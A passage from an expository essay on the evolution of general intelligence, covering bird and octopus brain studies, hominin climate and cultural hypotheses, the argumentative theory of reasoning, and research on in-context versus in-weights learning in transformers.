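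Other parts of Kanazawa's hypothesis are harder to defend. He predicts that evolutionarily new behaviours will correlate with higher IQ, but Egeland reports the criticism that the hypothesis yields contradictory predictions. Reading a novel, for example, could count as new because novels are recent, or as old because following a story is ancient. Such correlations would also be weak evidence about why general intelligence evolved. Egeland adds that human intelligence doesn't appear to be specialised for one domain. People whose ancestors never left Africa reason about unfamiliar problems as everyone else does, so general intelligence probably evolved before the migration.

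### Birds in new places

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, larger brains evolved because they help animals deal with new or changing conditions. People have unintentionally tested this by releasing animals in countries where their species had never lived. In a worldwide record of more than 600 bird introductions, species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also tended to innovate more, which seemed to explain their success better than other effects of a large brain.

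*Smart Moves* reports the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Food may be too scarce there for an animal to feed a large brain easily, which would fit the evidence from fruit flies that better learners compete less well when yeast runs short. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no evidence that brain size affects which parrots breed in the wild in the United States. Only the time since they were first introduced mattered. But the paper calls its analysis cursory, and parrots generally have large brains, so comparing them with one another leaves less room for an effect.

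In 1921, observers in Swaythling, in southern England, first saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps to drink the cream, and by 1949 the birds were doing it in hundreds of places. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* draws on more than 2,300 reports of innovation by wild birds. Bird families with larger brains innovate more, even after correction for how much researchers have studied them. But relative brain size explains only 13.4 percent of the variation between families in how many kinds of technical innovation they show. Boldness probably matters too, since a bird has to approach an unfamiliar object to discover food in it.

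Introducing birds to new places shows what a large brain does for them now, but large brains may have evolved for some other reason. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) compared the brain sizes of more than 1,200 species with satellite measurements of how much plant growth varies where they live. Larger brains were more common where plant growth varied more. Their reconstruction of the birds' evolutionary history is consistent with brains growing after species moved into more seasonal regions, but they could not exclude the opposite order. According to Birding Wire, a 2017 study by Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero supported the opposite order, finding that species that already had large brains were more likely to colonise variable places. If so, environmental variation affects which birds can live in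 a place but doesn't explain how their brains became large.

Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, found a second pattern that the basic correlation doesn't show. Among 1,280 bird species that don't migrate, medium-sized brains are the most common in most of the world. But in cold regions with harsh, unpredictable winters, both large and small brains are more common than chance would predict, and medium ones are almost absent. The 623 migratory species in the study, which leave before the winter, showed no such split.

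The large-brained residents eat rich food and raise few young, and many survive the winter by storing food or switching between ways of finding it. The small-brained ones include grouse, which live on buds, twigs and conifer needles. This food is available all winter but takes a large gut to digest. Grouse also have large bodies, which lose heat slowly and can go longer without food, and they produce many young, so their numbers recover after a bad year.

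The drought calculation helps explain why both ways of life can last. A bird that can digest pine needles may survive a hard winter as well as a clever one, and a larger brain would then use more energy without helping it survive. A bird with a medium-sized brain may do worse than either, because it isn't clever enough to find rich food under snow but needs too much energy to live on needles. One reason for caution is that the test treats each species as an independent data point. The grouse share an ancestor that probably already had a small brain and ate leaves, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

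Variable winters are also only one of several influences on brain size. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species and found that brain size depends strongly on how chicks develop and on how and where adults forage. They think that birds that catch food in difficult ways need large brains to control their movements. A brain that evolved for catching insects in flight might also help a bird cope in a new country, even though it didn't evolve for that purpose.

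### Clever animals with short lives

Octopuses have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate, but they don't fit the usual picture of an animal that can support a large brain. They have short lives and many predators, and most adults live alone. They produce thousands of young, which get no parental care and mostly die before adulthood. Yet octopuses explore objects, play, use tools and can tell individual humans apart.

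Octopuses' short lives are less puzzling if the number of useful choices in a life matters more than its length in years. In Lange and Sprekeler's example, a single trial could be worthwhile in a life of 14 choices. An octopus has no shell and hunts many kinds of prey, so it may make that many choices in a night. It also avoids part of the bootstrapping problem that a human baby faces, because it starts tiny and its brain grows as it becomes able to catch more food.

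The octopus therefore counts against any theory that flexible behaviour requires a long childhood or learning from others. It is weaker evidence that a changing environment produces general intelligence, because many of its neurons control its eight boneless arms, and an animal can be curious and quick to learn without being able to reason through an unfamiliar problem. One group of animals also doesn't show how often a short life and a large brain can evolve together.

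### Variable climates and human ancestors

In the 1990s the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts applied a similar idea to human evolution. He proposed that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) lived in places that kept switching between wet and dry, or wooded and open. In his account, genes that suited hominins to one habitat were lost when it disappeared, whereas genes for flexible behaviour did well in all the habitats. Potts called this variability selection.

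The slowness of the changes is a problem for the idea. The cycles in the Earth's orbit that drive much climate change take tens of thousands of years, or roughly a thousand generations. If flexibility lowers reproduction by 5 percent and the climate stays the same for just 200 generations, a flexible type that began as half the population would shrink to fewer than one person in 28,000, and would probably die out before its flexibility was needed. If flexibility lowered reproduction by only 0.1 percent, the flexible type would keep more than a third of its original ratio to the others even after 1,000 generations. Slow swings could therefore preserve kinds of flexibility that barely reduce reproduction, such as a broad diet, but they could hardly sustain a large brain. For that, the unstable periods would also have to bring droughts or other crises every few generations.

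*Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution* (Potts et al., 2020) reports evidence of environmental instability from a sediment core in southern Kenya. The core covers about a million years and comes from a site 24 kilometres from Olorgesailie, where archaeologists have found stone tools from much of that period. About 400,000 years ago, the supply of fresh water and the mix of grass and trees began to fluctuate more widely, partly because movements of the Earth's crust broke up the landscape. Between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, the people of Olorgesailie stopped making large hand axes and began making smaller, more varied tools, some from stone that came from far away.

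The timing fits only loosely. At Olorgesailie, erosion has removed most of the layers between the two kinds of tools, so nobody knows whether the new tools appeared before or after the fluctuations began. The new tools also don't prove that people's abilities had changed, because people who could already reason might have invented them when conditions became harder.

J. Tyler Faith and colleagues criticise this kind of argument more generally in *Rethinking the ecological drivers of hominin evolution* (2021). They think researchers have relied too much on matching dates in the climate record with dates in the fossil record. The fossil record is incomplete, so a species is usually older than its oldest known fossil. The two records also cover different timescales and areas, since a sea-floor core may reflect the climate of half a continent while a fossil site may reflect only a single lakeshore.

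Dates can easily match by chance. Suppose the climate shifted 20 times in three million years, at widely spaced dates, and researchers count a new species as a match if it appears within 50,000 years of a shift. Those windows cover two thirds of the period, so about two thirds of new species would match even if climate had no effect on them. Correlations with brain size can mislead for a different reason. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* plots hominin brain volumes from 3.2 million to 10,000 years ago, and they rise fairly steadily. Anything else that rose over that time, including climatic variability, would correlate with them.

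Faith and colleagues recommend starting from a theory and testing what it predicts. Variability selection predicts that other animals that lived through the same fluctuations should also have become more flexible. There is some sign of this at Olorgesailie, where smaller relatives with broader diets replaced many large, specialised grazing mammals over the same period. But none of those animals evolved anything like human reasoning. If variability favoured general intelligence in hominins, something about how hominins lived must have made reasoning a better response for them than a smaller body or a broader diet.

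## What human ancestors may have needed reasoning for

Researchers have proposed four main ways reasoning may have helped hominins: getting food by working out causes, learning and improving a culture, dealing with other people, and arguing. Each proposal has to explain what problem recurred often enough for selection to act on it, why a narrower ability, such as an instinct or a good memory, would have solved it less well, and why people still had little need to reason on an ordinary day.

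| Use of reasoning | Problem that recurred | Why a narrower ability would not do | Why people would still reason rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting food | Prey and plants have defences | Each species needs a different trick | People can repeat a trick that works |
| Culture | Survival takes more skills than one person can invent | The skills differ from place to place | Copying usually works |
| Other people | Rivals and allies react to what one does | Rivals learn to counter a fixed tactic | Custom settles most dealings |
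| Arguing | Others may be mistaken or lying | People can disagree about anything | People agree about most everyday matters |

### Outwitting plants and animals

Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Animals defend themselves by running, hiding or growing armour, and plants by making poisons. Most predators and plant-eaters can get past a new defence only by evolving, which takes many generations. An animal that reasons about causes may find a way past it in an afternoon, long before its prey can evolve a response. John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the cognitive niche in 1987.

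Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters look for a certain cloud of insects, which shows that a burrow is in use. They burn old termite nest at the entrance, seal any other holes where smoke comes out, and put their ears to the ground to hear where the animal is moving. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. He pulled the vine out and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt.

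Most of this hunt followed a known procedure, and the man used the vine only when that procedure failed. We would expect this pattern if reasoning is useful but rarely needed, although he may have seen someone else use a vine before.

Pinker also suggests why hominins took up this way of life when other animals in the same changeable places did not. Hominins already walked upright and had hands that could grip, so anyone who thought of a better tool could make it and carry it. They ate some meat, which takes more cunning to get than fruit, and they lived in groups, where one person's discovery could spread. He concedes that nobody can test this statistically, because humans are a single case.

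Other evidence for the cognitive niche also fits the rival accounts. Among hunter-gatherers, men produce less food than they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. Hunting therefore takes years to learn, but men could learn it through practice and imitation. Pinker also predicted that genes affecting intelligence and language would show signs of past selection, and cited FOXP2, a gene needed for normal speech. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018) later examined a more diverse set of genomes and found no sign of recent selection on FOXP2. Earlier selection remains possible, but any account in which intelligence was useful would predict it.

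### Learning what nobody could invent alone

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that Pinker overrates what one person can work out. On King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35°C, the Netsilik Inuit made layered clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They built snow houses with entrance tunnels below floor level, which kept the heat in. To hunt seals, they laid a piece of down over a breathing hole and struck when the down moved.

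Sir John Franklin's expedition, the best-equipped Britain had ever sent to the Arctic, became trapped in the ice off King William Island in 1846, and everyone died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to dress, hunt and drive dogs, and brought his crew home. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen's party had only seven people.

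The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered that these tools existed and badly needed them, since caribou and fish were hard to catch without them. Yet despite their general intelligence and local knowledge, they did not manage to make the tools again until migrants from Baffin Island brought them back about 40 years later.

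If people depend so heavily on copying, it is less obvious what they need reasoning for. Boyd and colleagues propose that people trust their own observations when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten sees a clue that reveals the right way to do something. Everyone else copies the previous generation, and the right way changes once in 50 generations. The share of people who do it the right way settles at

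0.1 / [1 − (0.9 × 0.98)] = 85 percent.

But the ability to use such a clue benefits a person little. If she copied instead, she would be right 83 percent of the time, so using the clue raises her chance of being right by 17 percentage points, and only in one life out of ten. The average gain is 1.7 percent of the benefit of being right, which is hardly enough to support a large brain. The account therefore better explains why people rarely reason than why they can reason at all.

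The benefit would be larger if the same reasoning helped with many skills. With 20 skills, it would be about a third of the benefit of getting one right. Pinker points to another possible gain. Unlike someone who gives away a fish, someone who teaches fishing keeps what she gave, so a discoverer can help her children and trade what she knows for favours at almost no loss to herself.

Reasoning may also have evolved along with the ability to learn from others. In *Social learning and evolution*, Van Schaik and Burkart (2011) argue that animals with more chances to learn from others should acquire more skills, and they find this in comparisons of wild ape populations. The evolutionary version of their cultural intelligence hypothesis assumes that selection for social learning automatically improves individual learning, according to *The Ecology of Social Learning in Animals and its Link with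 Intelligence*. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats advanced human cognitive abilities as consequences of selection for passing on culture, rather than as its original cause.

The assumption matters because remembering a hundred recipes is different from inventing one. In a culture with many useful skills, natural selection would favour people who could remember them, whether or not those people could reason.

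### A simulation of brains and culture

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated how brains and culture might have driven each other's growth. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten animals and ran for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five to six million years of human evolution. A larger brain can hold more knowledge, but the risk of dying rises with the square of its size. Without any knowledge, an animal with a brain of size 50 has a 25 percent chance of dying, and one with a brain of size 100 is certain to die. Knowledge lowers this risk, can increase an animal's share of the offspring and lets its group grow. Animals can learn alone or from others, and their tendency to do each evolves.

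Under most settings, the animals came to learn mainly by themselves, but under a narrow range they came to rely almost entirely on one another. In that range, larger brains, larger groups and more knowledge reinforced each other. This outcome required accurate copying, and it helped if the animals were also good at learning alone, because copiers need something to copy. The outcome was less likely when a few knowledgeable animals had most of the offspring, and populations then tended to get stuck with large brains and little copying.

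Muthukrishna and colleagues compared the simulated species with real primates. Among the simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, brain size had a correlation of 0.72 with group size, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. Its correlation with social learning was also 0.72, compared with 0.69 in primates, or 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry. These two results are not really independent, because the simulation's measure of social learning was multiplied by group size to imitate field observations, which left the two measures with a correlation of 0.98. The match was poorer for the length of the juvenile period, which had a correlation with brain size of 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in primates.

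*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) describes a simulation that also produced runaway growth, most readily when some copied behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group. So culture could plausibly have supported a large brain, but neither result shows that such a brain would be able to reason. Muthukrishna and colleagues' model assumes that a larger brain is always better at learning alone, whatever caused it to grow. Evidence that primate species which copy more also invent more makes this assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

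*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* presents a model in which social learning takes hold reliably only among agents of intermediate ability. Less able agents have neighbours who are not worth copying, and more able agents don't need to copy. Humans seem to be an exception, since they are very able but also depend heavily on others. The paper suggests this may be because people keep changing their own environment.

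### How much people understand what they copy

The two niches overlap. Pinker's includes language and shared know-how, and Boyd and colleagues accept that flexible thinking matters. They disagree mainly about whether people understand the practices they depend on.

People often don't know why their traditional practices work. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins, but they give different reasons for these shared taboos. Bitter manioc needs careful preparation because it contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm in the long run. But the armadillo hunters evidently knew what smoke does in a tunnel. People seem to understand a practice when its causes are easy to see, and to rely on tradition when they are hidden or slow.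 The wheel experiment left open how much understanding is needed to improve a design.

Reasoning, copying and luck all helped improve the Greenland kayak. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to keep his kayak steady enough to shoot from. Trailing a line behind it failed, so he fixed a board to the stern, half out of the water, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but they were embarrassed by their clumsy boards and hid them below the waterline, where the boards worked. The story shows how improvements accumulate without a genius, which is why Boyd and colleagues tell it, but Reimer still had to see that something that worked on a ship might help a kayak.

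### Dealing with other people

The social brain hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in groups. Nicholas Humphrey proposed an early version in 1976, and Robin Dunbar later found that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. A rival who has been tricked once will watch for the same trick, whereas soaking a root works however often people have done it before. If each gain in cleverness makes rivals more dangerous, selection can keep favouring cleverness long after food has stopped being a problem. Richard Alexander argued in 1989 that this happened to humans once they had mastered most other dangers and become their own main competitors. This would help explain why the animals around them did not evolve the same way.

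Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that formal versions of the hypothesis describe at least four different processes. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Cheats and the partners who try to detect them may drive up each other's intelligence, larger groups may be harder to coordinate, groups that cooperate well may defeat others, and males who learn better tactics may win more mates.

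Some social problems may not need general reasoning. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. When Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the rule in 1982 to one about who may drink beer, nearly three quarters of people correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person.

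Leda Cosmides took results like this as evidence that people have a specialised mechanism for catching cheats. Others think the familiar rule is easier to understand. If Cosmides is right, people solve one of the most important problems of group life with a narrow mechanism, so social competition is a weaker explanation for general intelligence.

Living in a group can also reduce the need to think, so larger groups don't always require cleverer members. In *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) argue that group life removes some kinds of uncertainty while creating others. For example, a forager whose camp shares its food has less need to plan for a day when she finds none.

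*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* tested the social account against the cultural one. Children aged three to seven watched a social interaction that they could either copy or use to get more stickers from a partner. They mostly copied, even after several rounds and even though copying sometimes earned them fewer stickers. This fits the cultural account, but young children depend on adults for almost everything, and a talent for outmanoeuvring rivals might develop later.

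### Reasoning as argument

People learn a great deal from what others tell them, but a speaker may be wrong or may want to deceive them. Even a speaker nobody trusts can give reasons, and listeners can judge those reasons for themselves. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved so that people could give and judge reasons in this way. Their argumentative theory predicts that people will mostly look for reasons that support their own side, and that the first reasons they find will often be weak, since listeners will point out the flaws. It also predicts that people will be much more demanding of arguments they disagree with.

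The theory predicts that people who reason badly alone will do better in a discussion. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students the original Wason task. Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9 percent solved it, compared with 75 percent of the 20 groups of five or six.

A group might succeed because one member already knew the answer and convinced the others. If 9 percent of people can solve the task alone, about 40 percent of groups would include someone who could. The groups did much better than that, which suggests that some worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. But 32 people are too few to estimate the solo rate precisely. If it were 20 percent, about 70 percent of groups would include a solver. Either way, discussion helped groups settle on the right answer, though this task has an answer that people can prove, which a quarrel over where to camp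 usually doesn't.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested whether people judge an argument more strictly when they think it is someone else's. They gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. Participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the argument was actually their own, and the experimenters told them they had originally given a different answer.

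About half (53 percent) later said they had noticed. Of the others, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones (66 percent against 41 percent), and the share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 percent.

The 56 percent is less striking than it sounds, because it is close to the 50 percent expected if people chose between the two answers at random. They also had a reason to keep the answer they believed was theirs, since people generally give more weight to their own opinions than to other people's, as Trouche, Johansson and colleagues note in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018). The difference between 66 and 41 percent is better evidence, because neither random choice nor stubbornness alone would separate good arguments from bad ones.

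To check whether a second look at the problem could explain the rejections, Trouche and colleagues ran another experiment in which people gave a quick answer first, then saw the problem again when they wrote their argument, before the switch. Of those who didn't notice the switch, 58 percent rejected their own argument. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises a separate objection that the analysis left out everyone who noticed, and these people tended to be better at the problems. Of those who had answered correctly, 64 percent noticed, compared with 41 percent of those who had answered wrongly. The people who remained may have paid little attention to their own answers, so the result may not apply to careful reasoners.

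Mercier and Sperber (2019) report another test, in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to affect their judgement, as one would expect if arguments let people learn from those they don't trust.

These experiments show that people reason well in disagreements, but not that reasoning evolved for arguing. The forager who inferred from the pigs' digging that there was food underground had nobody to persuade. Her sister could have judged this argument only if she also understood that animals dig for a reason. So some ability to reason about causes probably came before argument. Argument also depends on language, and nobody knows how much of the human brain's growth happened before people could speak well enough to argue.

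### What brain size can and cannot show

Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of diet and social life on brain size by comparing more than 140 primate species. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but group size and other measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25 percent larger than leaf-eaters of the same weight. Finding ripe fruit may require a better memory for places and seasons. But fruit also contains more energy than leaves, so it may have allowed larger brains without making them more useful.

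Such findings are fragile. Andreas Wartel and colleagues (2019) tested every combination of six commonly used predictors of primate brain size. Which predictors seemed to matter depended on which others the analysis included and which brain measurements it used. Body size explains most of the variation in brain size between species, and the remaining predictors are correlated with one another, so a small change in the analysis can change which of them appears to matter. Wartel and colleagues concluded that the data do not justify singling out any of the explanations they examined.

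Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) calculated how a brain should grow if the skills it provides must bring in the energy it uses. In their model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissues and the rest of her body. Her brain gives her skills, which she uses to get more energy. She may face challenges from nature, either alone or with partners, and she may compete against other individuals or as part of a group against other groups. González-Forero and Gardner looked for the mixture of challenges that produced a brain and body of human size.

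In the model that fitted best, 60 percent of the challenges were individuals facing nature alone, 30 percent were individuals facing nature with partners, 10 percent were competition between groups, and almost none were competition between individuals. These percentages are not measurements of how hominins lived. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because an individual could rely on her partners' skills instead of growing a larger brain. Brains reached human size only if skills kept improving with further learning, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible by giving people more to learn, so the result doesn't favour the cognitive niche over culture.

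González-Forero's successor model, in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), follows brain size as it evolves and reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. It assigns the cause differently. Selection acts on the follicles in the ovaries that release eggs, and brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with them. A standard equation for two correlated traits shows how this can happen:

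change in brain size = G × (selection on brain size) + C × (selection on follicles),

where G is the genetic variation in brain size and C is its genetic covariance with follicle number. If the first kind of selection is zero, brains still grow as long as C and the second kind are positive. A challenging ecology and, apparently, culture matter because they produce the correlation as individuals develop.

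Large brains could still have been useful to their owners under this model. "Selection on brain size" here means the effect of a larger brain on reproduction when everything else, including the number of follicles, stays the same. A brain that brings in energy for making follicles can be very useful without having this direct effect. The two models therefore differ more in how they divide up the causes of brain growth than in their accounts of what a brain does.

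Neither model has a component specific to reasoning, and brain size is a poor stand-in for it. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of living people and found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from Indonesia, apparently made stone tools with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. A raven can solve the string problem with a brain of about 15 grams. Brains also evolve to be larger for other reasons, such as better eyesight or finer control of the hands.

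### Wallace's problem again

Wallace underestimated how much thought a forager's life takes, but he also asked why foragers had the abilities needed for mathematics or law when they had no use for either. Most of the four accounts treat abstract thought as a by-product but disagree about what it is a by-product of.

Pinker argues that abstract reasoning comes from reasoning about space and force. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that an inheritance went to Fred or that a meeting went from three to four. The same inferences work in each case. A messenger who has gone to Istanbul is no longer in Paris, and money that has gone to Fred no longer belongs to its previous owner. Pinker cites two kinds of evidence that the shared wording is more than a convention. A child asked "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", a use of space for time that she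 is unlikely to have heard from an adult, and in experiments, spatial tasks interfered with thinking about time. On this view, an ability that evolved for throwing and tracking can also be used to reason about numbers.

If the cultural account is right, Wallace was wrong to compare the results of European schooling with a forager's daily work. Many people developed algebra over centuries, as they did the harpoon and the snow house, and hardly anyone could invent any of these alone. Foragers' children can learn algebra just as professors' children can, but both need to be taught. On this account, humans evolved the ability to learn any kind of difficult skill.

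In the argumentative theory, abstract thought is closer to what reasoning was originally for, because a mathematical proof is an argument that a listener can check without trusting the speaker, and only the subject matter is new. Social competition alone explains abstract thought least well, since it is hard to see how keeping track of allies would lead to geometry unless people could also apply their reasoning to other subjects, as Pinker supposes.

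If abstract thought is a by-product, people should find it harder than reasoning about the things their ancestors dealt with, and Pinker points out that they do. In most times and places, people have counted exactly only up to about two, and students' untrained ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's. The two versions of the Wason task show the same gap. Most people can check a rule about drinking, but few can check one about vowels, although the logic is identical.

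## When trained networks acquire general procedures

Nobody can rerun human evolution in a steadier climate to see whether people would still have become able to reason, but researchers can run this kind of experiment on artificial neural networks. They can choose what a network learns from, repeat the training hundreds of times, and test whether the network has memorized answers or learned a procedure that also works on new problems.

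Training reduces a network's error, or loss, by slightly adjusting the strengths of its connections, called weights, after each set of examples. In-weights learning stores information in the weights during training. In-context learning occurs when a trained network adapts to examples in its input (the prompt) without changing its weights. A language model can name the capital of France because of in-weights learning. If a user writes in the prompt that a "dax" is a red root and then asks what colour a dax is, the model can answer by in-context learning, even if the word never appeared in its training.

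As with Lange and Sprekeler's networks, training corresponds roughly to evolution and in-context learning to learning within a lifetime.

### Remembering a label or copying it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked what kind of training data leads to in-context learning. They trained transformers, the networks behind language models, on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight characters with number labels, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In many prompts the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy its label from there.

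Two tests distinguished these methods. One used new characters with random labels, so only copying could work. The other ended with a familiar character that had not appeared earlier in the prompt, which left memory as the only method that could work.

Networks copied from the prompt more when more of the training prompts contained repeats, when there were more characters to memorise, when a character's label could differ between prompts, and when the handwriting varied more. They usually remembered less under these conditions. This is close to what Stephens found for animals, since each condition makes the prompt more useful or memory less useful. Ordinary text has similar properties; for example, a rare surname may appear ten times on one page and then not again for thousands of pages.

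Most of the networks were good at only one of the two methods, memorising characters or copying labels. But when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in a language, the networks memorised the common characters and could still copy labels for new ones. People similarly handle everyday situations by habit and work out what to do in unusual ones.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. In-context learning appeared and then faded as in-weights learning slowly replaced it. This was unexpected because every training prompt contained the right label and the networks were already answering every prompt correctly. But the loss kept falling, because it also depends on how much probability a network gives the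 right answer.

Making the networks deeper did not preserve in-context learning. It faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorise, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading altogether.

### How many tasks it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder procedure than copying a label. Each task had a hidden rule that multiplied each of eight input numbers by its own fixed amount and added the results, plus some noise, to produce one output number. A prompt gave up to 16 examples, and the network had to predict the outputs. The team varied how many different rules appeared in training.

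Suppose, to simplify, that each rule is a straight line through zero and training included only lines with slopes of 1 and 4. A prompt then gives one point, with an input of 1 and an output of 2, from a new line with a slope of 2. A method limited to the training lines weights each slope by exp(−error²/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. With the team's value of 0.25, it puts 99.8 percent of the weight on a slope of 1, and more points like this push that weight closer to 100 percent. Ridge regression, a general method, estimates the slope as 1.6 after one such point and 1.95 after ten.

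Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on up to about 64 rules behaved as if they were relying on a memorised set of those rules. Networks trained on more rules did increasingly well on new ones. The effect of giving a network more examples of the same rules changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that point, more examples moved the network towards the memorised set, while above it they moved the network towards a general method that also worked on new rules, even though the memorised set would still have given a lower training loss. Larger networks needed more rules to reach this point, and penalising large weights reduced the number needed.

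Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the turning point and the fading by a trade-off between loss and complexity. In simplified form, a network should come to rely on memorised tasks when

number of training examples × loss saved per example > extra complexity of storing the tasks.

As an invented example, suppose that each stored task adds 20 units of complexity. With 100 tasks, if memorising saves 0.1 units per example compared with the general method, it becomes the better strategy after 20,000 examples. With 1,000 tasks, the general method does nearly as well as memorising, so memorising may save only 0.05 units per example and become the better strategy only after 400,000 examples. Ten times as many tasks therefore make the switch to memorising take 20 times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in real networks,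 too, the time before memorising took over grew faster than the number of tasks. Their full model, with only three adjustable parameters, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training in three kinds of task.

On this account, a general procedure takes up less room than a large store of answers. In the drought example, by contrast, general reasoning carried the extra burden. So an animal may need a larger brain in order to reason, while a larger network may have less need of a general procedure because it has more room for answers.

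### Varying stability and cues

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested the two biological conditions directly. They trained small transformers under 273 combinations of settings, with three runs of 50,000 steps per combination.

In one task, the network saw ten points from a wave, A sin(x + φ), and had to predict another point on it. The height A and the position φ changed at every training step according to

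new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × random value.

The value of α sets the environmental stability of the task. When α is 1, the wave never changes, and when α is 0, each wave is unrelated to the last. Ku and colleagues varied cue reliability by adding noise to the ten points.

The other task used 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. A prompt contained two labelled characters followed by a third that matched one of them. The chance that the hidden labels flipped between training steps determined how stable the task was. The chance that the labels in the prompt were correct, which ranged from 50 to 100 percent, determined how reliable the cue was.

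To find out which method a network was using, they gave it prompts that contradicted its current training environment. Its predictions could then be close to the answer the prompt implied or to the answer the environment implied. The preference score is

error relative to the environment's answer / sum of the two errors.

If a network's error is 0.1 measured against the prompt's answer and 0.4 measured against the environment's, its score is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.8. A score near 1 means the network relies on the prompt, and a score near 0 means it relies on its weights.

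Stable tasks favoured in-weights learning, and volatile tasks favoured in-context learning as long as the cues were reliable. (One subheading in the paper says stability favours in-context learning, but the text and graphs show the opposite.) With the characters, networks switched to relying on their weights only when labels hardly ever changed. Comparing p and q, as with the forager's river and hill, helps explain why. Each training step had 128 prompts, so a given character came up for prediction about once every 13 steps. At a stability of 0.95, a label remembered from the character's last appearance would be right only 76 percent of the time, so a prompt that is right 95 percent of the time is a better guide. At 0.999, the remembered label would be right 99 percent of the time.

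The waves are a less clean test of stability because raising α also makes them more alike. The formula for changing them averages each new draw with the old ones, so at α = 0.8 their heights and positions vary only a third as much as at α = 0. Some of the apparent effect of stability may therefore come from having fewer distinct tasks, which Raventós and colleagues found to favour memory.

The one exception was that networks kept relying on the prompt when its labels were always right, even if the characters' labels never changed. An animal in that position should evolve a fixed response, because keeping the ability to learn takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may take almost no extra resources in a transformer, or that 1,623 labels are too hard to memorise when copying already works. Another possibility is that training ended too soon. Singh and colleagues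 also used fixed labels and prompts that were always right. Their networks' in-context learning was still getting stronger after 500,000 steps, ten times as many as Ku and colleagues used, and faded only later.

### Which method comes first

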